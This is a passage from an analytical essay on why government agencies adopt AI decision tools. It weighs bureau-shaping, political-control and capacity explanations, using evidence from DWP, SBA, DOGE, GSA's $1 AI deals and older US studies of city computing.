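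Tests elsewhere have given the original model less support. Dollery and Hamburger compared Australia's federal agencies in 1982–83 and 1991–92. Of 67 agencies created between those years, only 15 clearly came from splitting policy work from delivery. An agency's core share did not help to predict whether its staff grew. Tax and regulatory agencies expanded from about 16,800 staff to 25,500, while contracts and control agencies shrank. The priorities of the Labor governments of the time explained the pattern better than officials' preferences did. The model did correctly predict that officials would not effectively resist the commercialisation of internal services.

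Officials' tastes may also affect which jobs they take more than what their agencies do. Gains and John (2010), in *What Do Bureaucrats Like Doing?*, surveyed English local government officials and found that people with different interests sort themselves into different types of job. If so, the managers of an agency's fraud unit may well like data and enforcement, while the managers of its local offices may not. The agency's leaders would then get quite different advice about the same AI tool depending on whom they asked.

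### Computers in 42 American cities

While bureau-shaping concerns the work senior officials want to give up, another line of research, which began in the 1970s with studies of American local government, concerns the control they want to keep.

Computers were then spreading through city halls, and scholars disagreed about who would gain power from them. Kraemer and Dutton (1979), in *The Interests Served by Technological Reform*, set out five hypotheses:

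- **Bureaucratic politics:** top managers gain, because computers help them to supervise staff and to back up their recommendations with information.
- **Technocratic politics:** technical experts gain, because only they understand the systems. In city government these were planners trained in statistics and modelling.
- **Old-style politics:** elected mayors and councils gain, because they formally control the organisation.
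- **Pluralistic politics:** no single group controls computing, so managers, experts and politicians all gain.
- **Reinforcement politics:** whoever already controls the city shapes the technology to suit themselves, so the winners differ from city to city.

The researchers collected data in 1976 in 42 cities with more than 50,000 inhabitants. All of the cities already used computers, but they were chosen to vary in how advanced their computing was and how it was organised. Managers, mayors, council members and planners filled in questionnaires. Six investigators then spent an average of three person-weeks on each city, interviewing officials and reading records. The investigators wrote a history of computing in each city and judged whether it had raised, lowered or not affected the influence of each kind of official. When they disagreed, they went back to the history.

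The study concentrated on data banks, which held facts about the city's people and economy, and operational systems, which held the government's own records of spending, staffing and workload. Officials used both less than the theorists had expected. Any given kind of official routinely used data banks in only about a tenth of cities, although about half of city managers routinely used operational systems to monitor departments and make decisions.

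Computing had changed the influence of at least one official in about 80 per cent of the cities. Planners and top managers each gained influence in about 27 per cent, mayors in 19 per cent and department heads in 18 per cent. Councils did worst, losing influence in 20 per cent of the cities and gaining it in 5 per cent.

Kraemer and Dutton found that who gained depended on who already held power. The gains were widespread, which fits the pluralist hypothesis, but that hypothesis also implies that managers, planners and mayors should have gained in the same cities, and they did not. Mayors tended to gain in cities with strong mayors, and managers in cities run by a professional manager. In larger, more decentralised cities, planners and departments gained at the top manager's expense.

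Kraemer and Dutton used Anthony Downs's definition of a power shift as one person's gain at another's expense. Yet somebody gained influence in 54 per cent of their cities, while somebody lost it in only 27 per cent, so at least a quarter of the cities had a recorded gain and no recorded loss. In some of these cities, an official may have worked better without reducing anyone else's influence. In others, the people who lost influence may not have been scored, as with junior staff. Kraemer and Dutton note that managers clearly gained influence over subordinates by monitoring them.

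An AI decision tool has most of its effect at that lower level. DWP's advances model left relations between ministers and permanent secretaries much as they were, but it gave a specialist unit some influence over which claims caseworkers see. A study that scores only the people at the top would miss that change.

The method had other weaknesses, some of which Kraemer and Dutton acknowledged. They observed each city only once, although power shifts take time. The investigators used their own judgement to score who had gained, and they already knew who ran each city, which could have biased the scores towards reinforcement. The sample was small and entirely American, though they pointed to similar conclusions in other work, including a study of computing in the Soviet Union.

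### From mainframes to websites

In 1958 the management scholars Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler forecast that information technology would remove most middle managers and turn the organisational pyramid into an hourglass. In *Information Technology and Administrative Reform*, Kraemer and King (2003) looked back on such predictions after some 35 years of research on computing in government and business. They concluded that computers had made government more efficient but had not reformed it. They argued that people who expected reform had assumed that those in charge wanted their organisations to change, whereas the top managers who make the decisions about technology use it to get better information, control resources, justify their choices and look professional.

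The number of middle managers tended to rise where they decided how to use the technology and to fall where top managers decided, especially when money was short. This gives a more specific prediction for AI than the general claim about reinforcement. The same claims-processing software should reduce the number of supervisory posts in an agency where headquarters controls the project, but leave it unchanged or increase it where the operating divisions are in control.

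Kraemer and King also extended the argument to the internet era, drawing on the political scientist Jane Fountain's research into how US federal agencies used the web. Fountain had expected the internet to overwhelm existing organisations and bring rapid change. She found instead that even inventive uses were mostly superficial, and that agencies accepted them because they left "the deep structure of political relationships intact". Citizens could deal with the government online, while the departments behind the website kept their separate budgets, powers and committees.

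Fountain's technology enactment approach separates what a technology could do from what people in an organisation do with it. In *Bureaucratic Reform and E-Government in the United States*, Fountain (2007) emphasises formal institutions, such as laws and budget processes, and informal ones, such as networks, norms and trust. Her explanation relies less on self-interest than Kraemer and King's does. Two agencies might buy the same fraud model and use it differently because one has a law that limits data matching, or because its staff trust the analysts, even if nobody is trying to protect their position.

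Reinforcement, like self-interest, is easy to find after the event. Kraemer and King cite a public computer network in Santa Monica, California, that let residents exchange messages with the city and with each other. The network looks like the opposite of top-down control, but they count it as reinforcement because Santa Monica was already a liberal city that favoured participation. Kraemer and Dutton had a better safeguard because a city's form of government was on record and did not depend on who gained from the computers. A fair test on AI would also need a measure, predating the tool, of who controls the agency.

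The evidence is also old. Most of the studies behind the thesis date from the 1960s to the 1980s, and Kraemer and King complained that systematic research on the effects of computing in government had almost disappeared after that. They also admitted that experience outside the United States might differ. The systems in those studies mostly stored records and produced reports, which officials could ignore. An AI decision tool can select who gets investigated. Its supplier may understand it better than anyone in the agency, but none of the five 1979 hypotheses includes contractors.

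### What agencies computerise first

If computing serves whoever controls an organisation, the choice of systems should reflect their priorities. Kraemer and Kling (1985) used this idea in *The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations* to explain why local governments computerised finance, policing and administration well before libraries and parks. In their account, officials use computers mainly to support traditional operations such as collecting revenue, enforcing rules and preventing fraud.

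Kraemer and Kling sent questionnaires to more than 700 American cities and counties, and about 80 per cent replied. They also compiled a list of 264 applications known to be in use in local government, and classified each by whether it served citizens directly or supported administration, and by how much control it gave over citizens or staff. The list let them compare the applications cities had with those they could have chosen. The shares for cities given below are calculated from the differences they report.

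| Type of system | Example | Share of the 264 known applications | Share of cities' systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with citizens, high control | Processing traffic tickets | 20% | 20% |
| Deals with citizens, low control | Dispatching fire engines | 19% | 10% |
| Administrative, high control | Controlling expenditure | 21% | 19% |
| Administrative, low control | Payroll | 40% | 51% |

The figures support only part of the thesis. Cities had about half as many low-control services for citizens as a random choice from the list would have given them. But they had systems for controlling citizens exactly in proportion to the list, and slightly fewer than that for controlling their own staff. They bought a disproportionate number of systems for routine administration. A city treasurer who wanted to save money on payroll would produce much the same pattern as an elite that wanted more control.

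Kraemer and Kling have better evidence that who runs a city's computing affects what it computerises. Low-control services for citizens made up 7.6 per cent of systems in 142 cities where the finance department ran the computers, compared with 10.3 per cent in 59 cities with an independent computing department. City size may account for some of the gap, since larger cities had more service systems anyway, but the difference is in the direction reinforcement predicts.

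Ministers do not always put enforcement first. Britain's Benefits Agency, the largest of the executive agencies, worked to targets that mainly reflected ministers' priorities, according to James. It processed claims faster, but in the early 1990s its targets focused less on fraud and error, and its work on both suffered. The department later tried to change the targets, with partial success. The Agency also did little to encourage people to claim, although around a quarter of those entitled to its main benefits were not receiving them. Ministers' priorities moved from speed to fraud, but unclaimed benefits never became a high priority.

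If officials adopt what strengthens their position, models that look for unclaimed benefits should arrive later than fraud models and receive less funding, even where they are no harder to build. A benefits agency can use much the same records for both, but finding overpayments gives its managers savings to report, while finding underpayments adds to spending.

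## The view that politicians and central offices decide

A benefits agency that puts fraud detection ahead of finding unclaimed benefits may be doing what its ministers asked. On this view, politicians and central offices, such as a treasury or the White House budget office, set agencies' goals, appoint their leaders and provide their funding. Officials' own preferences affect the speed and quality of the work more than its direction.

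Since the 1980s, several political scientists have argued that politicians can control an agency without understanding its work if they can set the procedures it must follow. This responds to the objection Niskanen would have made, that sponsors know too little to control an agency.

### Control by structure and procedure

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, explained why legislators cannot simply correct an agency that departs from the law they passed. They used two policy dimensions, but one is enough to follow the argument. Suppose a law leads an agency to investigate 5 per cent of benefit claims, as a compromise between a House of Representatives that wanted 2 per cent, a Senate that wanted 4 and a president who wanted 8. Each can block a new law, if we ignore Congress's power to override a veto.

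The agency then raises the rate to 7 per cent. The president prefers this to the original bargain and will veto any bill that lowers it. The agency can set any rate from 2 to 8 per cent without being overruled, because any change within that range makes either the House or the president worse off. If it set the rate at 12 per cent, all three would want a lower one, but the president would accept only a rate above 4 per cent. They would settle somewhere between 4 and 8 per cent, and probably not at 5. McCubbins and colleagues note that the outcome can differ when the same players deal with each other repeatedly, as agencies and budget committees do every year.

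McCubbins and colleagues concluded that politicians do better to constrain an agency before it acts. A legislature can require officials to announce a change, collect comments and publish their evidence, which gives opponents time to object. It can also decide who has to prove what. A drug company must prove its product is safe, whereas a regulator that wants to ban a chemical must prove it is dangerous. McCubbins and colleagues call this stacking the deck in favour of the groups that the law's supporters wanted to help. If those groups' preferences change, the agency's decisions should change too, without a new law.

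In *The Political Economy of Law*, the three scholars, writing together as McNollgast, distinguish two ways to watch an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for misconduct themselves. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for the people affected to complain. Suppose the agency in the example wants to investigate 8 per cent of claims, and each point above 5 per cent costs a claimants' group $20,000. If a legal challenge costs $40,000, the group has no reason to sue until the rate passes 7 per cent. The agency therefore stops at 7, and nobody goes to court. If the group did sue and won, a judge could restore the 5 per cent rate, which Congress could not. Weingast used similar reasoning against scholars who took the rarity of congressional hearings as proof that agencies ran themselves.

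The alarm works only if the group notices the change. A new regulation that raises the investigation rate is public, but an analyst who lowers the cut-off score in a fraud model may not have to tell anyone. MPs who asked DWP how many claims its AI models referred for investigation did not get a figure, and a claimants' group would be even less likely to find out.

Evidence for the theory is mixed even in cases that don't involve software. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* studied a reform of Medicare's fees for doctors and found that officials responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. The theory predicts that the public comment procedure would favor those beneficiaries, and it did not, though Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways.

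The political scientist Terry Moe thought agencies' structures were much less deliberate. In a 1989 essay quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes, he wrote that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." Moe argued that an agency's opponents help to design it and ask for rules that hamper it. Its supporters add restrictions too, because they fear the other side will win the next election and redirect the agency. GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) reports that by September 2025, 94 AI requirements from laws, executive orders and guidance applied across the US government or had implications for all of it. Rules can pile up like this when many politicians each get something they want, even if none of them controls the result.

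William Howell and David Lewis pointed out in 2002 that when Congress will not create an agency a president wants, presidents often create it themselves. But they cannot fund it on their own. McNollgast describes a president's power over agencies as more negative than positive. Appointees can slow a programme or underspend its budget, but they are unlikely to succeed with a policy that Congress has not authorised. This suggests that politicians can stop an AI project more easily than they can make one work.

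### Moving decisions into software

Laws and procedures still leave many decisions to the officials who meet the public. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats and argued that their small judgements effectively make policy. A minister who wants benefit officers to accept fewer excuses for late claims has to send out guidance, retrain staff and check whether their decisions have changed.

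In a 2002 article, the scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis used Dutch student grants and traffic fines to describe how computers were changing the way officials decide cases. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials handle each case personally. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they enter the details into a computer that guides or limits their decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides the routine cases, and the remaining staff design the system, deal with complaints or answer questions. When a roadside camera catches a speeding driver, for example, the system can identify the car's owner and send a fine without any official judging the case. A minister can then make the rule stricter for every routine case with one change to the system.

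Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, extend the argument to AI that can match people at every kind of decision. One of several possibilities they call speculative is that such systems could reduce principal-agent problems by making an agency's decisions reliably follow the legislature's wishes. They also fear that a few people at the top could then control everything the agency does.

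Many laws depend on officials being lenient. American police rarely fine drivers who roll slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction. But when Tesla's driving software learned the same habit from human drivers, the road safety regulator had the company recall it. Software that enforced every benefit rule to the letter could be much harsher than legislators expected when they wrote the rules.

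Automation can also change who faces scrutiny without anyone ordering it. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), uses software to run audits by post. The software targets claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, because the returns are simple enough to check with fixed rules. Bullock and colleagues say this partly explains why recipients of the credit are audited at a high rate, which disproportionately affects Black single mothers. The example supports the claim that software can set outcomes across a whole agency, but it does not show that politicians chose this outcome.

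Control over software also does not guarantee control over how its findings are used. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study of a model that helped a tax department find fake firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no clear process for acting on the findings, and its response was slow and inconsistent. The people who design or supply a system may also understand it better than the minister who ordered it, in which case some power moves from caseworkers to specialists instead of to politicians.

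### Who takes the blame

Politicians who control a decision can be held responsible for it, so they don't always want control. McNollgast quotes the political scientist Morris Fiorina, who thought Congress had little reason to write detailed rules that would anger somebody. Its members could instead "let the agency take the blame and the Congressmen the credit".

In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood, a British scholar of government, described three kinds of strategy that officeholders use to avoid blame. They can try to change how the public sees a failure, for instance with excuses or a well-timed announcement. They can hand responsibility to somebody else, such as a contractor. Or they can choose ways of working that attract less blame, such as fixed procedures that replace personal judgement, or avoid risky activities altogether.

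An AI decision tool makes several of these strategies easier. A minister can point out that a supplier built the system and that it treated everyone by the same rules. A caseworker who approves each result may take the blame for a mistake that began with the model. Ministers are best protected when several organisations share the work, few documents are public and the people affected do not know that a model was involved. With DWP's advances model, the caseworker does not know that a model was involved either.

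Software can also make blame harder to escape. A wrong formula repeats the same error in every similar case, so lawyers and journalists can count the victims more easily than when a caseworker's bad decisions are scattered across many files. Emails, contracts and approval forms may show who chose the formula and who ignored a warning. Australian ministers and senior officials faced this problem when a royal commission investigated Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts.

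Hood's argument therefore limits how far the argument about system-level bureaucracy applies. To set outcomes directly, a minister has to leave instructions that others may later find, so a minister who mainly fears blame would rather have a vague policy, an outside supplier and a lower-level official to sign off the results.

### The American push of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 OMB's director, Russell Vought, ordered American agencies to "lean forward" on adopting AI and to remove unnecessary requirements (Vought, 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*). He gave the larger agencies 180 days to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI, using an OMB template. Every agency had to name a Chief AI Officer to champion its AI goals, and OMB would chair a council to coordinate the work across government. The order also applied to independent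 regulators, which a 2020 executive order on AI in government had left out. Agencies still had to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact uses.

The order fits the theory of control by structure. Vought did not need to know which tools would suit a given agency, because the order gave each agency officials whose job was to promote AI, along with deadlines and a requirement to publish plans. The order also required agencies to let their heads delegate accountability for accepting risks to other officials. Vought said this was to allow swift action, but it also makes a more junior official accountable if a decision goes wrong.

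DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting body, intervened more directly. President Trump created it on his first day back in office in January 2025, through an executive order that renamed the US Digital Service, an existing White House technology unit, and required agencies to set up their own DOGE teams. Its staff sought to cut jobs and contracts and used AI for some of the work. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had built a tool to identify contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool read only the opening part of each contract and sometimes greatly overstated the contract's value.

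Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders's opinion essay *AI in Government* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes another DOGE tool, designed to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. They found few examples of successful automation and few savings. They also complained that for months nobody outside could tell who was in charge of DOGE, which would have made it hard to hold anyone responsible for a mistake. Both are critics of the administration, so their essay is better evidence of what DOGE attempted than of its motives.

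DOGE is strong evidence that adoption can come from above. Agencies trying to protect their budgets and staff would not have invited in a team that wanted to cut both. Schneier and Sanders argue that AI could have helped staff work through disability claims and immigration cases, but the administration fired immigration judges despite a backlog of millions of cases. Political leaders could remove people quickly but found it much harder to build systems to do their work.

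The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans, advice and help to win federal contracts, instead paused all its AI uses in March 2025, according to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (2026). The agency wanted to check that they complied with recent executive orders and suited the priorities of a new chief information officer. An internal list from 2024 had included 21 uses at various stages, and officials told GAO that all of them were now paused or retired, or had never gone into use. The post of chief information officer had changed hands several times early in the new administration, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

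The pause began weeks before Vought's order to speed up AI, and it was still in force in April 2026, a year after the order. By then SBA had started seven small projects, mostly in IT and cybersecurity, along with a test of whether AI could report fraud in its programmes. None had reached its intended users. In March 2026, with the pause still in force, the agency met part of the order by publishing a list of these projects, its first public inventory. SBA's *AI inventory* (2026) presents the list as support for Vought's order.

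### Britain's spending controls

Britain's central government tried to influence departments' technology by controlling their spending. After the 2010 election, Francis Maude became the minister responsible for efficiency at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. He made departments seek approval for many kinds of purchase. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which the Cabinet Office set up in 2011, took on the checks for digital and technology projects. Its staff could refuse a project or make approval depend on changes, such as splitting a large contract among several suppliers. In 2014 the government announced that it would no longer allow IT contracts worth more than £100 million without an exceptional reason.

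This gave the centre more direct power than OMB's order did, because a department that ignored GDS could not spend the money. The National Audit Office later reported savings of more than £1 billion from the controls over five years. Such figures are the difference between planned and actual spending, so they depend partly on how ambitious the plans were.

Departments responded in different ways. GDS specialists helped DWP to redesign the Universal Credit system in 2013 but then withdrew, and the department built up its own digital team. Relations were much worse over a new system for paying subsidies to English farmers. The National Audit Office's 2015 review described serious conflict among the senior people involved, including officials from the Cabinet Office, the farming department and its payments agency. The online mapping tool failed in spring 2015, and many farmers had to apply on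 paper. GDS had influenced the design but could not make the organisations work together. It later relied less on judging projects one at a time and began reviewing departments' plans for the year or so ahead, which gave departments more say in how they met its standards.

### The same order, different responses

Agencies responded differently to the same order. Agencies as a whole reported far more AI uses in 2025 than in 2024, while SBA kept all its earlier uses on hold. Better reporting elsewhere may explain some of the difference, but SBA's response was still unusual. If orders from the top decided adoption, agencies should have responded in roughly the same way.

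Responses vary within agencies too. For its report on small business contracting, GAO interviewed officials in the offices that help small firms win contracts from the Army, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of Personnel Management. It chose these agencies because they had experience with relevant AI, but none of the four offices used AI for any activity. Some of the interviews may have taken place before the 2025 order, since GAO began the work in September 2024. Agencies had also responded unevenly to earlier orders. In 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including OMB itself, that had not fully carried out existing AI requirements.

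Supporters of the view can reply that politicians and central offices influenced agencies in other ways besides the April 2025 order. Congress sets agencies' budgets, the president appoints their leaders, and DOGE cut some agencies' staff more deeply than others'. Vought told agencies to make the most of existing investments and allocate suitable resources to AI, which is much easier for an agency with money to spare. SBA officials told GAO that cost and budget constraints made it harder to adopt AI in their work with small firms. The staff who had compiled the agency's AI inventory had also left, and in February 2026 officials were still working out how to replace them.

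This reply explains the start of SBA's pause fairly well. Officials stopped to check their tools against the president's orders and the priorities of their new technology chief, so they were arguably doing what their superiors wanted. It explains the length of the pause less well. By April 2026 SBA had still not finished updating its AI policies, although the White House had been asking for speed for a year.

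The view also becomes impossible to disprove if researchers attribute every difference between agencies to some signal from above. A fairer test would follow an agency through a change of minister or president while its staff, budget and data stayed much the same. If its choice of AI tools then changed to match the new leader's priorities, the politicians probably decided. SBA cannot provide this test, because its technology chief, its AI staff and its orders from the White House all changed around the same time.

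## The view that capacity matters more than self-interest

People who think capacity matters more than self-interest largely believe SBA officials who cite a tight budget and departed staff. They use "capacity" to mean the money, usable data, skilled staff and legal freedom that an agency needs to choose a tool, get it working and notice when it goes wrong. They argue that an agency without these will adopt little AI, whatever its officials want.

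### Work that others can check

Some public tasks also suit software better than others, and the American political scientist James Q. Wilson, who doubted that all agencies pursue the same goal, offered a way to tell which. In *Bureaucracy: What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It*, Wilson (1989) also named three constraints that make an agency harder to manage than a McDonald's. Its members cannot keep what it earns, its managers cannot move staff and money freely, and other people choose its goals. An agency head who wants to give up ten vacant posts to pay for a software licence may not be allowed to.

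Wilson also sorted agencies by whether managers can observe their outputs (the work staff do) and their outcomes (the effects of that work on society). Tavich (2017), in *New Zealand Productivity Commission Internship*, applied the scheme to the tasks of one New Zealand ministry. The last column below adds what a model could learn from the records of each task.

| Type of work | Outputs observable | Outcomes observable | Example from the ministry | What past records can teach a model |
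|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Paying pensions | The decision, and whether it was right |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Policy advice | What staff usually do |
| Craft | No | Yes | Helping people into work | Who succeeds, but not what helped |
| Coping | No | No | Child protection | Very little |

Most scoring models learn from past cases where the right answer was recorded. A pension office has many such cases. A job centre knows who found work but has a poor record of what its advisers did, so a model can predict who will find work but cannot show which kind of help to offer. Child protection workers use a great deal of discretion, and the effects of their decisions are hard to separate from everything else in a child's life.

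If an agency has data only on what its staff decided, a model trained on that data learns to copy their mistakes too. If staff refuse 300 benefit requests, 100 of them wrongly, a model that reproduced every decision would agree with staff 100 per cent of the time and still turn away 100 people with a good claim. DWP's advances model has a similar weakness, because the department measures it by what staff then decide.

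Language models such as ChatGPT make it easier for an agency to start using AI. They are already trained on general text, so an agency can ask one to summarise a child protection file without first collecting past answers to train it on. But someone still has to judge whether the summaries lead to better decisions, which is as hard as it was before.

Wilson warned readers to use the scheme "with caution", and Tavich found that some tasks did not fit. Fraud prevention, for example, is part of paying pensions, but it needs more discretion and is harder to observe. If ease of automation alone determined the order of adoption, fraud detection should come later than routine payments. Yet the one machine learning model that DWP had deployed by 2025 is used to detect fraud. That choice is easier to explain by what ministers and managers gain from it.

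Wilson's scheme offers a way to separate the capacity view from Niskanen's. Where a sponsor can count what an agency produces, it can work out the cost of each unit. An agency that wants to hide its slack should therefore be wary of AI in production work, whereas the capacity view predicts that AI will arrive there first. *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy* (Resh and Cho, 2019) provides a measure that researchers could use for this test. It codes more than 20,000 objectives that US agencies set between 2000 and 2012, according to whether success depended on the agency's own work or on things outside its control. It finds that filling more posts with political appointees was associated with worse performance in production and craft agencies. The data predate current AI tools, but the finding suggests that the agencies best suited to automation may also be the ones that politicians manage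 least well.

### People, budgets and approvals

According to Brookings, the US government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs since 2016, and only about 1,600 of the listings mention AI. The share grew from nothing in 2016 to about 8 per cent in 2024, when agencies posted 318 such listings. From the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026 they advertised 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Listings are a rough guide to skill, because agencies do not fill every post and some jobs meant to speed up AI adoption mention neither AI nor technology. Even so, an agency with no AI specialist cannot easily judge whether a supplier's model works.

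Funding is slow to arrive because agencies start preparing a budget about a year and a half before the financial year begins. They therefore have to guess what AI will be able to do and what it will cost. Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund partly to address this problem, and it has paid for more than 60 projects at 34 agencies. But applicants have to write detailed plans covering several years, and the fund generally expects them to repay the money from future savings or appropriations. A small agency may not have the staff to write the application. An agency that wants to keep its slack has a different reason not to apply, since repaying from savings means admitting that it has made them.

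Agencies also need approvals to use AI. Cloud services need a government security authorisation called FedRAMP, and each system needs its own authority to operate, which officials usually have to review after a major change. This process suits software that changes once a year better than a model that its supplier updates every few months. An agency that wants to survey the public about a tool may also need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which takes six to nine months.

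Old computer systems add to the difficulty, and the people who run an agency may not understand them. In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024), Jennifer Pahlka, a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, recalls working at California's unemployment agency during the pandemic. Of its 5,000 staff, a handful understood individual parts of the IT systems and nobody understood how they all fitted together. The agency had spent eleven years trying to buy a replacement. Pahlka argues that such agencies mostly need people who know the work well enough to see where existing AI would help, few of whom would need to be able to build a model.

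### Buying what suppliers offer

Agencies without their own experts rely on suppliers. Brookings found that agencies had built about half of undeployed projects in-house, while contractors were involved in 72 per cent of the deployed uses whose origin is known. Agencies may be able to build a prototype but need a supplier to make it work at full scale, or newer projects may rely more on in-house staff because agencies have become more skilled. A single year's inventory cannot show which explanation is right, and most entries do not say who built the system. Following the same projects from prototype to full use would settle the question.

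GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so the results do not represent federal buying in general. Some agencies decided what they needed and then looked for a supplier, while in other cases a supplier offered a product first. The software GSA bought to track building maintenance, for instance, came with a chatbot the agency had not asked for. New features arrive faster this way, but the contract may not cover testing them or what happens if their accuracy declines.

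A shortage of experts made it harder to choose AI software as well as to build it. Officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, told GAO that they had too little access to data scientists and engineers. The Veterans Affairs team buying software to help assess benefit claims struggled to decide how to compare the bids. Senior officials there said a contract could take two years to award.

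To save time, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a tool that drafted disaster plans for local communities, but then found that it could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award. On another project, it could not share a model's damage assessments with other agencies because it had not secured the rights to the data. FEMA had retired both tools by February 2026.

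Agencies also learned less from these purchases than they could have. Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts because the improvement it offered did not justify its cost. Staff did not record any lessons, although the department had several other AI projects for suicide prevention. None of the four agencies' policies required officials to record what they had learned, and all four agreed to GAO's recommendation to change this.

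The Pentagon's Maven programme, which uses AI to find possible targets in satellite and aerial images, shows that officials can get better at buying AI. Its early contracts were so vague that officials could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries. Later contracts had clearer requirements, and officials tried out several suppliers on small contracts before placing large orders. But Maven had money, high priority and years of practice, which few benefits offices can expect.

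### AI for a dollar

In August 2025 the government almost eliminated price as an obstacle to adopting AI. GSA arranged for agencies to buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each (GSA, 2025), and days later it offered Anthropic's Claude to all three branches of government, also for $1. Other suppliers charged less, including xAI, whose Grok models GSA made available for 42 cents per agency for 18 months.

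Agencies took up the offers quickly. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that by May 2026 they had placed more than 120 orders, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people, though many may not use them. An OpenAI spokesperson said that over a million people across federal, state and local government used ChatGPT. The article also cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27 per cent of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved. These levels of use suggest that many staff want AI and that the difficulty of buying it had held agencies back.

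These are mostly office tools, though. A $1 price doesn't clean up an agency's payment records or settle who is responsible for a wrong refusal, so the offers provide little evidence about the demand for AI decision tools.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, warned that staff would build habits around the cheap tools, leaving agencies with little bargaining power when the offers expired. The first renewals were milder than she had warned. GSA agreed a 27-month deal from October 2026 under which agencies pay for the ChatGPT they use at a 50 per cent discount, with no minimum order. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), the company also waived its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month and extended the terms to state, local and tribal governments. By late November, GSA's *Buy SI* listed Claude at 40 per cent off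 until January 2029. Google's Gemini was still available at 47 cents per agency, an offer that ran until February 2027, and the Grok offer also had a few months left.

Agencies that have switched to paying by use now pay more as their staff use the tools more. If agencies cut back sharply, they probably valued the tools at little more than a dollar. If they keep paying, either the tools are useful or staff have become too dependent on them to stop, as Tillipman feared, and spending figures alone will not show which.

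### How reasonable rules harden

Pahlka argues that well-meant rules also erode capacity, because they turn rigid as they pass down a cautious hierarchy, a process she calls the cascade of rigidity. Under a federal information security law, technical teams are supposed to choose the relevant safeguards, called controls, from a list of about 300. Pahlka says they routinely have to implement all of them. Even a simple website needs signatures from several layers of managers before it can launch, and most of those managers cannot judge which controls matter. A manager who approves a shorter list may be blamed if something goes wrong, and gains little if the project finishes early. So everyone asks for the full list, which adds months or years and leaves less time for testing.

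The effect grows with the number of signatures. If ten managers each have a 90 per cent chance of accepting the shorter list, and decide independently, the chance that all ten accept it is about 35 per cent.

Hiring works in much the same way. In 2017 a security researcher named Jack Cable beat 600 competitors in a Pentagon contest to find flaws in its software, then applied for a job there. Human resources staff rejected him because his CV did not seem to match the job description, and advised him to sell computers for a few years first. He got the job only after senior officials intervened repeatedly.

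Pahlka feared that the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI would harden in the same way. The order called for public consultation, studies of effects on different groups, and ways to appeal or opt out. If agencies consulted as they do for new regulations, which takes four years on average, the technology would be out of date long before they finished. Yet agencies reported more than twice as many uses of AI in 2024 as in 2023, while the order was in force. Better reporting explains some of that rise, and many of the uses were pilots, so the safeguards may still have delayed the most sensitive tools, but they probably did not stop adoption in general.

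Pahlka's account also depends partly on self-interest. The managers who insist on 300 controls are protecting themselves from blame, which is one of the motives Hood described. The agency ends up unable to act because each person in the chain has a good private reason for caution. Some technologists who had expanded successful pilots told Brookings that a supportive boss or an instruction from the White House gave them the cover they needed. We would expect this if they already had the skill but lacked protection.

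### The danger of waiting

Pahlka argues that the usual debate about AI in government focuses on misuse and neglects the risk that public agencies fall further behind private firms. Some advocates of faster adoption add that a state that lacks AI skills cannot govern AI. A regulator whose staff have never tested a model has to rely on what the developer tells it. A tax authority that checks returns by hand may not keep up with firms that use AI to find loopholes. An agency that has avoided AI for years may also have to buy it in a crisis, with no experienced staff and little time for testing.

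Slow, steady adoption does let officials make small mistakes first, as Maven's did. But adopting AI does not always build skill. Caseworkers who use a chatbot to draft letters learn nothing about how to audit a fraud model, and an agency that gets all its AI from suppliers may become more dependent on the companies it should be supervising. The argument best supports hiring and keeping people who can test AI systems, which an agency could do before it deployed any. It gives much weaker support for automating decisions about benefits.

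An agency head suffers little if the state as a whole falls behind, but would be held responsible for a tool that failed. So the danger of waiting also does not explain why agencies wait.

### Unable or unwilling

The weak point of the capacity view is that agencies partly choose their own capacity. They decide which skills to advertise for, whom to promote and which projects get the best staff. Human resources specialists often screen technical applicants alone, and many officials believe the law requires this. Pahlka points out that it does not, and that the government has successfully tried letting experts assess candidates. Agencies that still leave the screening to human resources specialists therefore contribute to their own shortage of technical staff.

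Pahlka compares two federal projects from 2024, neither of which involved AI. The IRS launched a free online tax-filing tool that 90 per cent of surveyed users rated excellent or above average. The Department of Education botched its new student aid form and lost track of 70,000 emails containing proof of parents' income. The IRS had put together its own development team, while the department relied on traditional contracts, though it had other options. Two cases cannot prove much, but they suggest that leaders can build capacity within the same federal system.

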